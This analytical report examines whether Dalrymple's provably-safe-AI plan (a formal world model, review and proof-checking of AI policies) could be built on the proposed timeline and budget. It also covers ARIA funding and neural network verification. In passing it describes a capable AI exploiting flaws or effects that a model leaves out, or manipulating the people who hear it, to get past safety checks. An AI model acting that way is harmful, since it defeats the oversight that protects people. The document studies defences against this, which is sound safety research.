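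In a comment on the same proposal, a reader who summarised part of the plan called the modelling "a herculean effort". The reader used a standard AI safety example in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate and do nothing else of consequence. Even this task needs a model with levels ranging from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates.

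Someone with years of practice in quantum chemistry simulation made the most specific objection, replying to Kolly and Segerie that the field was "not even remotely close" to the completeness they needed. Simulations could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor. Calculating how quantum mechanics affects the motion of atomic nuclei could take several days on hundreds of processor cores for a cube one nanometre across, and a cubic centimetre contains 10^21 such cubes. The usual approximations need much less computation, but a very capable AI might design something that depends on an effect they leave out, and the model would then not show the danger.

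Kolly and Segerie had already accepted that nobody could simulate a whole room molecule by molecule. They wanted the model to use the detailed level only where it mattered, such as when a robot was mixing chemicals. This requires much less computing, but someone still has to decide when the detail matters, and the commenter worried about cases in which nobody would think to check.

Dalrymple gave a fuller answer in the 2026 interview. He described the world model as a set of scientific assumptions for proving things, and said that it was "not a simulator". It could not predict the weather fifteen years ahead, but someone could use it to seek a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. The equations behind such a proof may be short even when solving them is extremely hard, and a computer can check a proposed solution without having to find one.

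For example, suppose a quantity *x* starts at 1 and obeys d*x*/d*t* = −*x*, and a neural network proposes an answer *y* that also starts at 1. The checker puts *y* into the equation and measures the mismatch, d*y*/d*t* + *y*. If the mismatch never exceeds δ in size, then *y* is always within δ of the true answer, whether or not the network is trustworthy.

This works less well when small errors grow. If the equation is d*x*/d*t* = *x*, a mismatch of size δ can become an error of δ(e^*t* − 1), which at *t* = 10 is about 22,000 times δ. The bound is still correct, but it is too loose to show that a plan is safe. Turbulent air and water often behave more like this equation, so a proof about them would need to rely on some quantity, such as total energy, that stays bounded even when errors in the details grow.

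The chemist's objection therefore concerns the time needed for proofs more than the time needed to write the model. People can write the basic equation of quantum chemistry in one line. But to use it alongside the simpler chemistry used to model a factory, they also need a bound on the simpler version's error, and for many materials nobody has one. Finding these bounds would take new research, which Dalrymple seems to underestimate when he writes of consolidating known science.

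A reader asked Kolly and Segerie whether the model would have to simulate hundreds of millions of intelligent people. One of them replied that it should not, because the system mainly has to avoid hurting people physically, which requires a detailed model of chemistry and physics but only a coarser one of economics and politics. The respondent warned that this was a simplified and "probably wrong" version of Dalrymple's view.

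Seven months later, in his ARIA paper, Dalrymple set the broader goal of models that "comprehensively capture" the physical phenomena and "social affordances" on which human flourishing depends. By "social affordances" he presumably meant the things a society makes it possible for people to do. This goal requires much more than modelling which actions would poison someone, and the two versions could easily differ by years of work. He never published a list of what a sufficient model must contain.

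### Keeping track of changes

The third part was the version-control software, which Kolly and Segerie compared to a combination of Git, the standard tool among programmers, and Wikipedia's review process. Under the annex, contributors should be able to build the model from small patches, each of which one expert in the field can fully understand. If a chemist corrects a reaction rate, the software should identify which models of factories and rivers depend on it, without rebuilding everything else. Dalrymple proposed to base this on existing mathematics for replacing one piece of a structure while keeping its connections intact, and for keeping two descriptions of the same thing consistent when someone edits one.

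Dalrymple gave no duration for this part, but a reader gave one for a closely related job. Kolly and Segerie thought that modellers would probably need a new programming language. The reader replied that a new language would have many bugs and no libraries of ready-made code, though these problems might go away over about five years if the language was much better than its rivals and industry widely adopted it. This was an offhand guess, but it is close to the low end of Dalrymple's estimate for the whole plan. The reader suggested using Haskell, an existing language, instead, and someone else thought Python would do.

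Requirements would also need tracking, because if the modellers replaced a single concept of "injury" with three that were more exact, somebody would have to rewrite every rule that mentioned injury. Another reader pointed out that new scientific knowledge could invalidate the model a policy had been trained on. The model would therefore never be finished, and the useful date would be when it first became good enough to rely on.

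In July 2026 Dalrymple said that programmers were only starting to write Kolm, a shared database that checks proofs while many contributors build them.

### Reading it line by line

Dalrymple cited Google's codebase as evidence that people could review the whole model. In the comments on his proposal, he wrote that the codebase had several billion lines, that at least three people had reviewed each one, and that it was highly reliable.

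The comparison shows that an organisation can review text on this scale, but it gives less indication of how long the review would take. At an assumed 200 lines an hour and 1,800 working hours a year, one person would need about 5,600 years to review two billion lines, and three reviewers per line would bring the total to almost 17,000 person-years. Dalrymple hoped the world model would be far smaller, because the best formal descriptions of the world might turn out to be "shockingly compact".

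Reviewing a scientific model also differs from reviewing a program, which a programmer can run to see whether it works. A scientist reviewing a formal model of a river has to judge whether it leaves out anything that matters, perhaps in unfamiliar mathematics. One objection listed beneath the proposal was that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple expected AI assistants to help, but warned that reading an AI's explanation could not replace understanding the formal text, because such explanations were often untrue.

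Kolly and Segerie say the plan involves reviewing 2 million scientific papers, "among which only a handful contain crucial information". This figure allows a rough calculation. They did not say how long each paper would take to review, so the times in this table are illustrative assumptions. The table again uses a working year of 1,800 hours.

| Papers needing human review | Hours per paper | Person-years | People needed to finish in six years |
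|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | about 1,100 | about 185 |
| 2 million | 10 | about 11,100 | about 1,850 |
| 2 million, with three reviewers each | 10 | about 33,300 | about 5,560 |
| 20,000 (one in a hundred) | 10 | about 110 | about 19 |

An hour is enough to read a short paper and compare it with a few equations, but probably not to decide whether those equations hold outside the conditions of the experiment. Ten hours seems more realistic for any paper a safety proof will depend on, though most of the 2 million papers would not need that long.

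On these assumptions, the reading alone does not rule out finishing in six years, since a large international project could employ even 5,560 people. But these people are not interchangeable. A specialist in soil bacteria cannot take over from a specialist in turbine blades, so a field with only a few suitable reviewers could delay every model that depends on it. The table also leaves out the time needed to settle disagreements and to review each model again after a correction.

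By 2026, Dalrymple had a larger workforce in mind, with "many thousands or hundreds of thousands" of scientists auditing the model with help from AI. A hundred thousand people could do the 11,100 person-years of work in about six weeks, if someone could recruit them, train them in the framework and divide the work cleanly. With that many reviewers, the organisation of the work would matter more than reading speed.

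Formally verified software, which the annex names as an intermediate step, is the closest existing practice. Examples include seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. In both cases, people wrote an exact specification and a computer-checked proof that the software satisfies it. Kolly and Segerie cite both projects but give no figures for the effort involved.

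The effort on those two projects would in any case be a poor basis for estimating the effort needed for the world model. The developers of seL4 could change their code when a proof became too difficult, but modellers cannot simplify a river or an immune system to make it easier to verify. CompCert required descriptions of programming languages and processors, which people had designed and documented, whereas the world model would have to describe things that nobody designed. Experience with verified software is more relevant to the last stage of Dalrymple's plan, the proof that a policy meets its specification inside the model.

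### Six years, sixty years and decades

The reader who thought sixty years more likely than six commented on Kolly and Segerie's post that the simulation "would take far longer to develop than the timeline outlined in this post". The reader based this estimate on intuition and did not break down the work. The same reader suggested summarising the plan as "The Truman Show for AI", after the film about a man who unknowingly grows up on the set of a television show.

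People who replied disagreed about what sort of model Dalrymple wanted. One agreed with the reader and accused Dalrymple of aiming for "infeasible rigor" in the hope of being more than 95% confident of success. This person thought a less precise model, with tests of the AI in many different simulated worlds, might give 80% confidence. Such a model would be quicker to build, but it would not provide the proof that Dalrymple's plan depends on.

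Someone else answered that the world model was "more like a very coarse projection of the world than a simulation". The AI does not have to believe that the model is real, so the model does not need realistic detail throughout. It can leave out the colour of a turbine, and perhaps the exact flow of air around each blade, as long as it includes every way the turbine could hurt someone. The same person found the technical challenges daunting on such a short schedule, but was more sceptical about governance and coordination.

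The coarse model answers the Truman Show comparison well. It is less clear that it saves decades, because if a model allows for everything the missing detail might do, it can turn out that no strategy passes, as in an over-cautious Super Mario game.

Another exchange under the post raised the problem for a single computer. A reader wanted a screen that reliably shows which program is running, and asked whether the world model would have to include every undiscovered security flaw that could be used to tamper with the screen. The respondent said it would not, because training could penalise any action that the model cannot confidently rule out as an attack, but this also forbids many harmless actions. The respondent admitted that "a sponge would do" if safety were the only requirement, and that how much one could still ask of the AI was "wide open".

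How long the model takes to build therefore depends on how much the finished system is supposed to do. A coarse model that permits only a few cautious actions might be ready in years. A system that has to run factories at full speed or end the acute risk period needs a model detailed enough to tell dangerous actions from useful ones that look similar. The sixty-year estimate and the coarse-model reply could both be right if they are about systems meant to do different things.

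The comparison with six years is also flawed because the six years run only until the consortium starts work, while the sixty years are for a finished model. It is fairer to compare the sixty years with Dalrymple's five to ten years, though the disagreement is still wide. The reader's guess is also at the top of the range he attributes to Leahy.

Dalrymple and Lynch used "decades of work" to describe how much there was to study, and they went on to write that benefits would not have to wait for decades. The phrase therefore supports the sceptics less than it first appears to. ARIA's workshop report compares the hoped-for language with the algebra of relations, which became the basis of modern database theory in 1970. Researchers have worked on databases ever since, and businesses started using them without waiting for that research to be finished. Similarly, a community could spend forty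 years on world modelling and have a sufficient model after eight.

The two statements conflict only if a sufficient model depends on results from late in the programme. Nobody could rule that out in 2023. The conjecture most important for joining all the models was the one that Dalrymple and Lynch called speculative, and they had not said which parts of the theory a first usable model could do without. The five-to-ten-year estimate therefore reflected confidence that the necessary results would come early.

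Dalrymple expected a fairly short project. *Research Agenda*, a separate proposal for producing a symbolic model of the world, also gives a fairly short timeline, with an optimistic guess of three to five years and less than a decade described as realistic. It assumes a small research group, perhaps followed by a larger engineering effort. Its method differs from Dalrymple's, so its estimate cannot confirm his. Both estimates came from people proposing their own plans, before anyone had built a large model by either method.

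By Dalrymple's 2026 account, the remaining work would have to go quickly to meet even the late end of his range. If the tools are ready at the end of 2027, five years remain until the end of 2032 to translate the science, review it, train a policy and prove it safe. Reviewing the 2 million papers at ten hours each would alone occupy about 2,200 people for all five years.

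## The estimates of staff and money

The main OAA documents contain no budget. The nearest thing to one is a comparison that Kolly and Segerie reported in April 2023. Dalrymple agreed with them that the world model would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but he believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva.

This is only an upper limit. A project costing $50 million and one costing $4 billion would both fall under it, and Dalrymple did not say how far below it he expected the cost to be. He proofread the post, so he presumably stood by the comparison, but the post doesn't explain how he arrived at it.

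### What the ceiling covers

Kolly and Segerie make the comparison while discussing whether anyone could build a good enough world model, so it probably covers only the cost of that model. The plan had other costs, and it is hard to tell where several of them belong.

| Cost | Under the ceiling? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing the world model | Yes | This is what Kolly and Segerie were discussing |
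| Computing power to run the model | Unclear | They assume that the model will not need too much, but give no amount |
| Training a policy and proving it safe | Probably not | They treat the expense of training as a separate criticism of the plan |
| Computers with proofs that they work as designed | Unclear | The post does not mention this cost |
| Income that AI companies lose by waiting | No | The companies would bear this loss outside the project |

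Computing could be a large expense, because training a policy means running the model an enormous number of times, and every added detail raises the cost of each run. The narrow AI systems would also train in separate simulators, each covering a small part of the world at a higher resolution than the main model.

The income that companies lost during the pause of a year or more could be even larger. Kolly and Segerie warned that a simulation needing a lot of computing would lengthen the pause. A company that postpones its next product for a year loses sales and may lose customers to a rival that did not wait. A science project's accounts would not include these losses, but they would matter a great deal to a chief executive whom Dalrymple was asking to join.

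### The ceiling in person-years

If one person-year costs $200,000, including overheads, $1 billion buys 5,000 person-years, or about 830 people for six years. The collider itself cost roughly $5 billion to build, and totals that include its detectors and years of operation are higher.

| Spending | Person-years | People employed for six years |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5,000 | about 830 |
| $5 billion | 25,000 | about 4,170 |
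| $10 billion | 50,000 | about 8,330 |

These numbers depend heavily on who does the work. A doctoral student costs far less than $200,000 a year, and an engineer at a leading AI company costs far more. At $500,000 per person-year, $1 billion pays for only 2,000.

At $200,000 per person-year, a single ten-hour reading of all 2 million scientific papers would cost about $2.2 billion, and three such readings about $6.7 billion. If the ceiling is $5 billion, the budget would cover one reading, with less than $3 billion left for everything else, but not three. Dalrymple must therefore have expected people to read only a fraction of the papers closely, or AI to do most of the reading. The workforce he described in 2026, of up to hundreds of thousands of scientists, would also strain the budget, since $5 billion would pay 100,000 of them for three months.

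Kolly and Segerie also compared the work to much cheaper projects. They described the world model as a combination of Google Earth and two video games, *Grand Theft Auto IV* and *Kerbal Space Program*. They noted that people had already made *Microsoft Flight Simulator* and *The Sims*, and they thought that extracting the science from the papers would be only a bit harder. A game studio spends a small fraction of what the collider cost. But this comparison assumes that AI will soon be able to write such games quickly. Most of the cost would then be for computing, and the table above would be of little use in estimating it.

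### From internships to a consortium

Dalrymple published no headcount for any stage of the roadmap. The first stage was small enough to estimate from the annex's list of projects, which has roughly nine topics, several meant for interns. One intern on each topic for three months comes to a little over two person-years, or about $450,000 at the rate used above, though interns would cost less than that rate.

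The annex gives no estimate of how many people each company might assign to the next stage, the projects inside AI companies, and does not specify whether Dalrymple would pay them. He wanted projects that needed a lot of computing power, so the companies would presumably have contributed both staff and machines, and their spending might never have appeared in a central budget.

His models for the consortium, the Apollo programme and the International Space Station, each cost many times more than the Large Hadron Collider. That need not contradict his ceiling, because he chose them to show how companies and countries could divide the work, whereas he used the collider to show how much the world model might cost. But a consortium that trained and deployed the finished system would have paid for much more than the world model, and nobody published an estimate of the full cost.

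Turan and colleagues designed their prototype as an open-source project that academics, practitioners and enthusiasts around the world could contribute to, with separate groups working on different parts at the same time. Using volunteers would keep the budget down. Volunteers could not have built the whole architecture, though, because it would eventually need AI at the frontier of capability, which the team did not want to make open source.

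### The shortage of experts

CERN could order much of the collider's hardware from manufacturers, but the world model required people with rare skills, and a larger budget does not quickly increase the number of such people.

Kosoy counted only three people who fully understood infra-Bayesianism. Kolly and Segerie called this a significant obstacle to a large international project. Experts from many sciences would have to check models written in a framework that almost nobody knew. Kolly and Segerie saw some hope in software such as AlgebraicJulia, which tries to make category theory usable by non-mathematicians.

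Even explaining the theory was difficult. Someone offered $500 for explaining it in the language of game theory, and others raised the total to $1,480. No entry did quite what the organiser had asked for, and three-quarters of the money went to a non-technical introduction. ALTER, a non-profit, offered $50,000 and a possible job for the best substantial contribution to Kosoy's research agenda submitted before October 2023.

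The remark about three people probably overstates the problem for the OAA. Dalrymple mostly needed credal sets. In a footnote to his December 2022 proposal, he noted that researchers had rediscovered these many times, under names such as "imprecise probability" and "robust Bayes". People who know those fields could have learned what he needed without mastering the whole series. ALTER's topics, by contrast, included infra-Bayesian physicalism, one of the extensions he did not plan to use.

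People who could combine this kind of probability with category theory and formal verification were scarcer. ARIA evidently did not think it could hire an existing community. Its first aim in choosing whom to invite to its March 2024 workshop was to assemble the "nucleation cluster for a new R&D community". It wanted the group to centre on applied category theory, with links to formal verification, AI safety and machine learning.

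The project also faced competition for applied category theorists. The mathematician John Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, wrote that they were "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is". One start-up, Symbolica, raised more than $30 million and hired several of them, then fired some after disagreements about the company's direction.

### How many people worked on it in 2023

A November 2023 survey of AI safety research estimated that the equivalent of about five full-time staff were working on the OAA. It named Dalrymple, Evan Miyazono and Daniel Windham. The survey included a warning that it probably contained more than ten errors and that many of its numbers were guesses.

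| Research area | Full-time jobs | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| The OAA | about 5 | very roughly £50 million |
| Kosoy's agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism | 2 | not given |
| Formal definitions of boundaries | 1 | under $100,000 |
| "Provably safe systems", a closely related plan | about 1 | not given |
| OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI | about 30 | about $100 million of computing |
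| Reverse-engineering neural networks in full | about 80 | many millions of dollars |

The OAA and the three areas closest to it had about nine full-time jobs between them, possibly fewer, because Dalrymple is listed under two of the headings.

The £50 million would have come to £10 million per person if it had already been available, but most of it was presumably what the compilers expected the British government to spend in later years. They also listed the estate of the computer scientist Peter Eckersley and an unnamed future funder of Atlas Computing. Chipmonk and colleagues describe Atlas as the organisation "intended to house OAA", but the nearly $1 million it had when it announced itself would have paid for only about five person-years. The AI Objectives Institute, which published the prototype roadmap, had a few million dollars for all its work.

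### The objections to the ceiling

Ruling out undiscovered security flaws might take proofs about the software and hardware themselves. The reader who asked about such flaws said that if computers with these proofs cost much more than ordinary ones, that would be a clear argument against Dalrymple's ceiling.

Someone replied that current methods often save effort by overestimating what a program might do. Suppose a program holds a number *x* between 0 and 10 and calculates *x* − *x*, which is always 0. A checker that tracks only ranges subtracts the range 0 to 10 from itself and finds that the answer is between −10 and 10. It works quickly and never misses a possible value, but it cannot prove that the answer is not negative. On a large system, such false alarms could block much useful work.

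The reader then set a budget equal to the cost of the Large Hadron Collider. The budget had to cover the proofs and any loss of speed, and the resulting software had to compete with ordinary software. The person who replied, a non-expert, thought absolute guarantees of this kind were too hard at the time.

Loss of speed is a serious cost because it recurs. If verified software ran at four-fifths of normal speed, a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing would need a quarter more computing to do the same work. That would add $2.5 billion a year, so in two years the company's extra spending would be about as much as the collider cost to build.

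The exchange did produce an easier version of the task. The proof could be about each action, and show only that what the AI is about to do is extremely unlikely to exploit a flaw. The reader had first assumed that the proof had to be about the state of the computer, which would mean showing that it contains no exploitable flaw at all. If the AI wants to change one setting on a grid controller, the checker would need an account of what that change can do, but could ignore most of the controller's other software. The reader agreed that this seemed easier, but still expected nothing competitive soon, and regarded computers as the easy case. It was much less clear how anyone could prove that a sentence would not manipulate the person who heard it.

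Greenblatt, in his later review beneath Kolly and Segerie's post, thought the objection held. As he understood it, Dalrymple would want proofs about everything on the computer, in which case checking one action at a time would not be enough. He also asked how the plan would let AIs write software for people to use. Software is hard to cover with the cheaper method of checking single actions, because a program stays on the computer after the AI has written it, and a flaw in it could do harm months later. The budget might therefore cover a system that only operates existing machines but not one that also writes their software.

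He also doubted the ceiling more generally. He thought it "very implausible" that making a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the collider, particularly given the limits on computing. For example, he did not think anyone could build and run a robot factory that was provably safe by Dalrymple's method, and he considered this close to the minimum that would make the AIs useful.

Greenblatt gave no cost estimate of his own, and his objection is as much about difficulty as about cost. The collider's builders knew the physics that their magnets relied on, but for many materials nobody yet has the error bounds that the world model would need, and the cost of finding them is hard to estimate. The same uncertainty makes Dalrymple's figure hard to defend. He would have needed some idea of how many such gaps there were, and neither he nor Kolly and Segerie published an estimate.

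### What the British grant paid for

ARIA's programme provided the first large sum for this line of work. Baez gives its budget as £59 million. Segerie's figure of $74 million over four years is about the same at $1.25 to the pound.

At $200,000 a person-year, $74 million pays for 370 person-years, or about 92 people for four years. That is $18.5 million a year, which was a lot for AI safety. The annual budget of the Center for AI Safety, a well-known non-profit, was about $10.6 million, and that of the research group Redwood was $5.3 million. One reader of Kolly and Segerie's post thought Dalrymple's group might be the best-funded in the field apart from the company Anthropic, and wondered why they never heard about it.

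The ARIA funding was about 1.5% of the $5 billion ceiling. This is not evidence that the ceiling was too high or too low, because ARIA was not trying to build the full world model. The money had to cover the mathematical theory, software to implement it, an interface for users, the training of AI systems and trial applications.

In February 2025, Baez listed nine projects in category theory that the programme was funding, with 26 named members. They varied a good deal in size and subject:

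- Sam Staton's team at Oxford was the largest, with nine people working on imprecise probability, random processes and version control for world models.
- Fabio Zanasi, at University College London, was developing rules for reasoning with diagrams of random processes.
- Amar Hadzihasanovic and a colleague in Tallinn were extending Petri nets, a standard way to draw systems in which events use up and produce things, to systems that switch between modes of operation.
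- David Corfield, an independent researcher, was using category theory to get past the limits of traditional formal tools in philosophy.

The grant also created jobs and led people to relocate. Three young mathematicians at the Topos Institute in Berkeley, including Dalrymple's co-author Owen Lynch, won funding and were moving to Britain to work at a new branch. A non-profit in Glasgow was designing programming languages based on category theory with ARIA's support. Funding could therefore increase the number of experts within about a year, although many of these people were already category theorists and only had to change subject.

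Combining their work was harder. The teams were designing different mathematical languages, and David Jaz Myers of Topos was supposed to integrate them all, which Baez called "a huge job". If every pair of languages needs its own translation, nine languages need 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 translations, and 22 languages need 231. A common framework reduces this to one translation for each language, but then most of the work falls on the few people who understand the framework. The conversion from dollars to person-years doesn't account for this difficulty, because it counts each additional mathematician as equally useful.

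Dalrymple dealt with the problem by narrowing the project. Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (20 November 2025), on his blog Azimuth, that about 60 people were meeting in Edinburgh for the programme, but that "all but a few teams have been cut off from the main project". He added that the teams that were cut off could now do whatever they wanted, which suggests that they kept their grants and no longer had to fit their results into the main project. Baez was not part of the programme but had spoken to several people who were, and he apologised in advance for any mistakes.

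By Baez's account, three parts remained. First, Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and probably two others would build software for programming with the concepts of category theory. Second, Myers would continue developing his general framework for making large systems out of smaller ones, and he, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others would write the long thesis explaining how everything fits together. The third part was a set of example applications, including a version of Petri nets that Jade Master would work on. That makes about nine people, plus some whom Baez did not name or did not know about.

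## The assumption that AI would help write and check the world model

The nine or so people who stayed on ARIA's main project were designing a language for world models. A group of that size could not also have written the world's science in that language, and Dalrymple was counting on AI to do most of the writing and help with the proofs. Without AI, neither his estimate of five to ten years nor his ceiling on the cost would have been plausible.

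The argument has five premises, which Dalrymple and his collaborators stated in separate places between December 2022 and August 2023.

| Premise | How they put it |
|---|---|
| 1. People could not write the model in time without AI | Dalrymple thought it would be "hard for unaided humans"; Kolly and Segerie called the plan "impossible right now" |
| 2. AI at or near human level could write most of it | Kolly and Segerie gave the job to "near-AGI-level language models"; Dalrymple, in *A list of core AI safety problems*, gave it to "human-level AI systems" |
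| 3. People could still review the result | Dalrymple compared the remaining human work to code review |
| 4. AI this capable would exist before dangerous AI | Kolly and Segerie hoped for help from "almost general AIs but not yet too dangerous" |
| 5. AI could speed up the search for proofs enough to check a large policy | Dalrymple relied on "highly capable AI heuristics" in December 2022 and on "superintelligent heuristics" in August 2023 |

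Hardly anyone disputed the first premise, but the schedule also depends on the others. Without AI to help write the model, the sceptics' estimates of several decades look reasonable. If people cannot review what the AI writes, the model might be ready early, but nobody could vouch for it. If proof search stays slow, the policy would still be unchecked even with a finished, trusted model.

### Writing the model

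In 2023 Kolly and Segerie had little evidence for the second premise. They thought there was some hope in early work on autoformalisation, in which AI translates ordinary scientific or mathematical text into a formal language. By late 2026 AI could do this for research mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who introduces the piece, suspects he would not have believed this in 2024.

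AI can also write enormous amounts of formal text. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean over 11 days. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long. Five days later Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both versions passed his checks.

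At that speed, the writing itself would take up little of Dalrymple's schedule. If each of the 2 million scientific papers needed 100 lines of formal model, which is only a guess, the model would be 200 million lines long. Claude wrote the Fermat proof at about 1.2 million lines a day, and at the same rate it would write the whole model in under six months.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of work, though. A mathematical paper contains or cites nearly everything that its formal version needs, whereas a paper on river flooding may omit half the conditions under which its equations hold. Lean also checks each step immediately, so the AI can discard failed attempts and try again, thousands of times if necessary. A computer can reject a river model that contradicts itself, but it cannot detect from the text alone that the real river floods at a lower level than the model predicts.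 Segerie judged that AI-written PRISM models were "kind of already here", but he was assessing whether AI could write in the language, which is the easier half of the job.

### Reading what the AI wrote

Nobody read 17 million lines to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

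- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Understanding the proof has taken longer. Rubinstein's guide to it, which he wrote with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

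This is good evidence for Dalrymple's division of the work, in which people check only scientific principles and requirements, because these are "vastly simpler than engineering blueprints". It is much weaker evidence for the third premise. A computer can read a proof in people's place because the proof serves only to establish a statement that people have already understood. People still have to read the world model, as they do the statement, because it consists of definitions and assumptions.

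Even a few lines of definitions can be difficult to read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right, but an expert would notice at once that it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0^*n* + 0^*n* = 0^*n*.

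Longer statements are harder to check. The company Axiom had recently announced an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To know what the formal theorem means, someone has to read roughly 5,600 lines of definitions, which would take one expert 28 hours at 200 lines an hour. The writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, though the proof was new and somebody may well do so later. A world model would be far longer, and it would describe things that are less well understood than these groups, which mathematicians documented thoroughly decades ago.

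According to the same account, the strongest evidence that Axiom's definitions are correct is that the system proved the theorem, since a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false. A proof that a policy is safe doesn't support a world model in the same way. Leaving a danger out of the model makes the proof easier, so a successful proof could be a sign that the model is wrong.

Reviewers also cannot assume that formal text matches the document it came with. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those 290, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did, and the blog's writer suspects some of the translations were unfinished. Someone reviewing a scientific model would need to catch similar gaps, such as a formal version of a toxicology paper that covers only one of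 the two ways the poison acts.

AI-written text can be correct and still not worth keeping. Avigad and colleagues describe a project on the densest packing of spheres, in which a company's AI finished the formal proof before the mathematicians did. The team found that the code wasn't worth cleaning up, so they threw it away and wrote a better version, again with a lot of help from AI. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to review such text line by line. The rewriting of the Riemann proof is more encouraging, because Sernau's group also produced a 300,000-line edition meant for readers. If AI can shorten a world model as drastically, Dalrymple's hope for a compact one becomes more plausible. However, a computer could confirm that the short proof establishes the same theorems as the long one, whereas somebody would have to decide which details of a world model don't matter before anyone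 could confirm that a shorter version is as good.

In the comments on his December 2022 proposal, Dalrymple wrote that the modellers should discard any AI output that people cannot understand and go on with the rest. He believed this was feasible for world models but not for policies, since even a simple game such as Go has strategies better than any that people understand. The rule lets people review the whole model but can make it less accurate. If an AI predicted the weather better than any theory that meteorologists could understand, the world model would have to use a less accurate theory that they could understand, with wider margins for error.

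### Whether the model fits the world

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions. Suppose an AI writes a formal description of a hospital's backup battery and assumes that it loses 1% of its charge a day. A computer could correctly prove that a full battery stays above 80% for two weeks. If the real battery loses 5% a day, it falls below 80% on the fifth day. Somebody has to measure the battery to find the mistake, because the proof itself contains no error.

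Critics had made this objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also wanted provably safe AI, and Dalrymple wrote that he had once been among them. By December 2022 he had come to think that people could plausibly make good enough models, though probably only with sets of probability distributions. For the battery, the modellers might allow any daily loss from 1% to 6%, and the two-week proof would then correctly fail. But somebody would still have to choose the 6% limit, using measurements of similar batteries and a judgement about how unusual this one could be.

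Research on neural networks already has this problem on a small scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a network predicts how to run an electricity grid. Programs have to prove that the predictions keep voltages, power flows and generator output close to their permitted limits as demand varies. The winning program settled 68 of the 69 questions, but the test's designers note that their way of varying demand does not exactly match physical laws. In another test, about the stability of a small drone, the designers replaced the equations of flight with a neural network that approximates them, because the programs could handle it more easily. The programs settled every question, but their results apply to the approximation rather than to the original equations.

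AI can help find such mismatches by comparing a model with existing records or suggesting which measurement would be most informative, but it cannot speed up a battery's discharge or a river's seasonal changes. Dalrymple's schedule depended on rarely having to wait for such measurements, so it mattered that he saw the modelling as mostly consolidating known science.

### Proving things about a large policy

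The fifth premise depends on the difference between finding a proof and checking one. Suppose a store holds 10 units of reserve energy. Every hour it gains or loses one unit, and the chance *p* of a loss is at most one in three, though nobody knows it exactly. To limit the risk that the store ever runs out, an AI might propose the score *V*(*n*) = (1/2)^*n* for a store with *n* units. The checker only has to confirm that the expected score never rises from one hour to the next:

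(1 − *p*)·*V*(*n* + 1) + *p*·*V*(*n* − 1) = *V*(*n*)·(1/2 + 3*p*/2) ≤ *V*(*n*) whenever *p* ≤ 1/3.

The score is 1 for an empty store and 1/1,024 at the start. Because its expected value cannot rise, the chance of ever running out is at most 1 in 1,024. One line of algebra covers every future hour and every permitted value of *p*. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and Dalrymple listed one version among the kinds of certificate he had in mind. Finding a good score for a real system is hard, and the score may itself have to be a neural network.

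The policy is a neural network too, so the checker also has to determine what it might do across a range of inputs. In the most common type of network, each neuron passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The checker first calculates rough limits on every neuron. Where a neuron's input could be positive or negative, the checker can split the problem into those two cases and calculate again. This method is called branch and bound. Fifty undecided neurons could lead to 2^50 cases, or about 10^15, but a good choice of which neuron to split first often settles the question after a few splits. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced an efficient way to combine the splitting with fast calculation of the limits.

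Kolly and Segerie credited branch and bound with the growth from a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. The first figure is roughly right, perhaps a little low. *Verification Taxonomy*, an online guide to the field, puts the exact solvers of 2017 to 2019 at hundreds to about a thousand neurons. Kolly and Segerie did not mention which property the researchers proved, and neither figure means much without it. For large networks it was usually local robustness. If the network labels an image "cat", the verifier proves that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by at most a tiny amount, such as one step on a scale of 255, but it does not prove that the network will label a different photograph of a cat correctly.

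In August 2023, Dalrymple cited the competition as evidence that people can prove that a property holds for every input in a range. In this selection from the 2026 results, a question counts as settled if a program proved the property or found a real counterexample.

| Network | What the programs had to prove | Settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (300 neurons) | The advice obeys ten safety properties | 186 of 186 |
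| Nine control tasks, with two to six quantities | A safety certificate holds in every state | 12 of 12 |
| Electricity grid (up to 680,000 parameters) | Predictions stay close to the grid's limits | 68 of 69 |
| Image classifier with 200 labels (3.6 million parameters) | Tiny changes do not alter the label | 178 of 200 |
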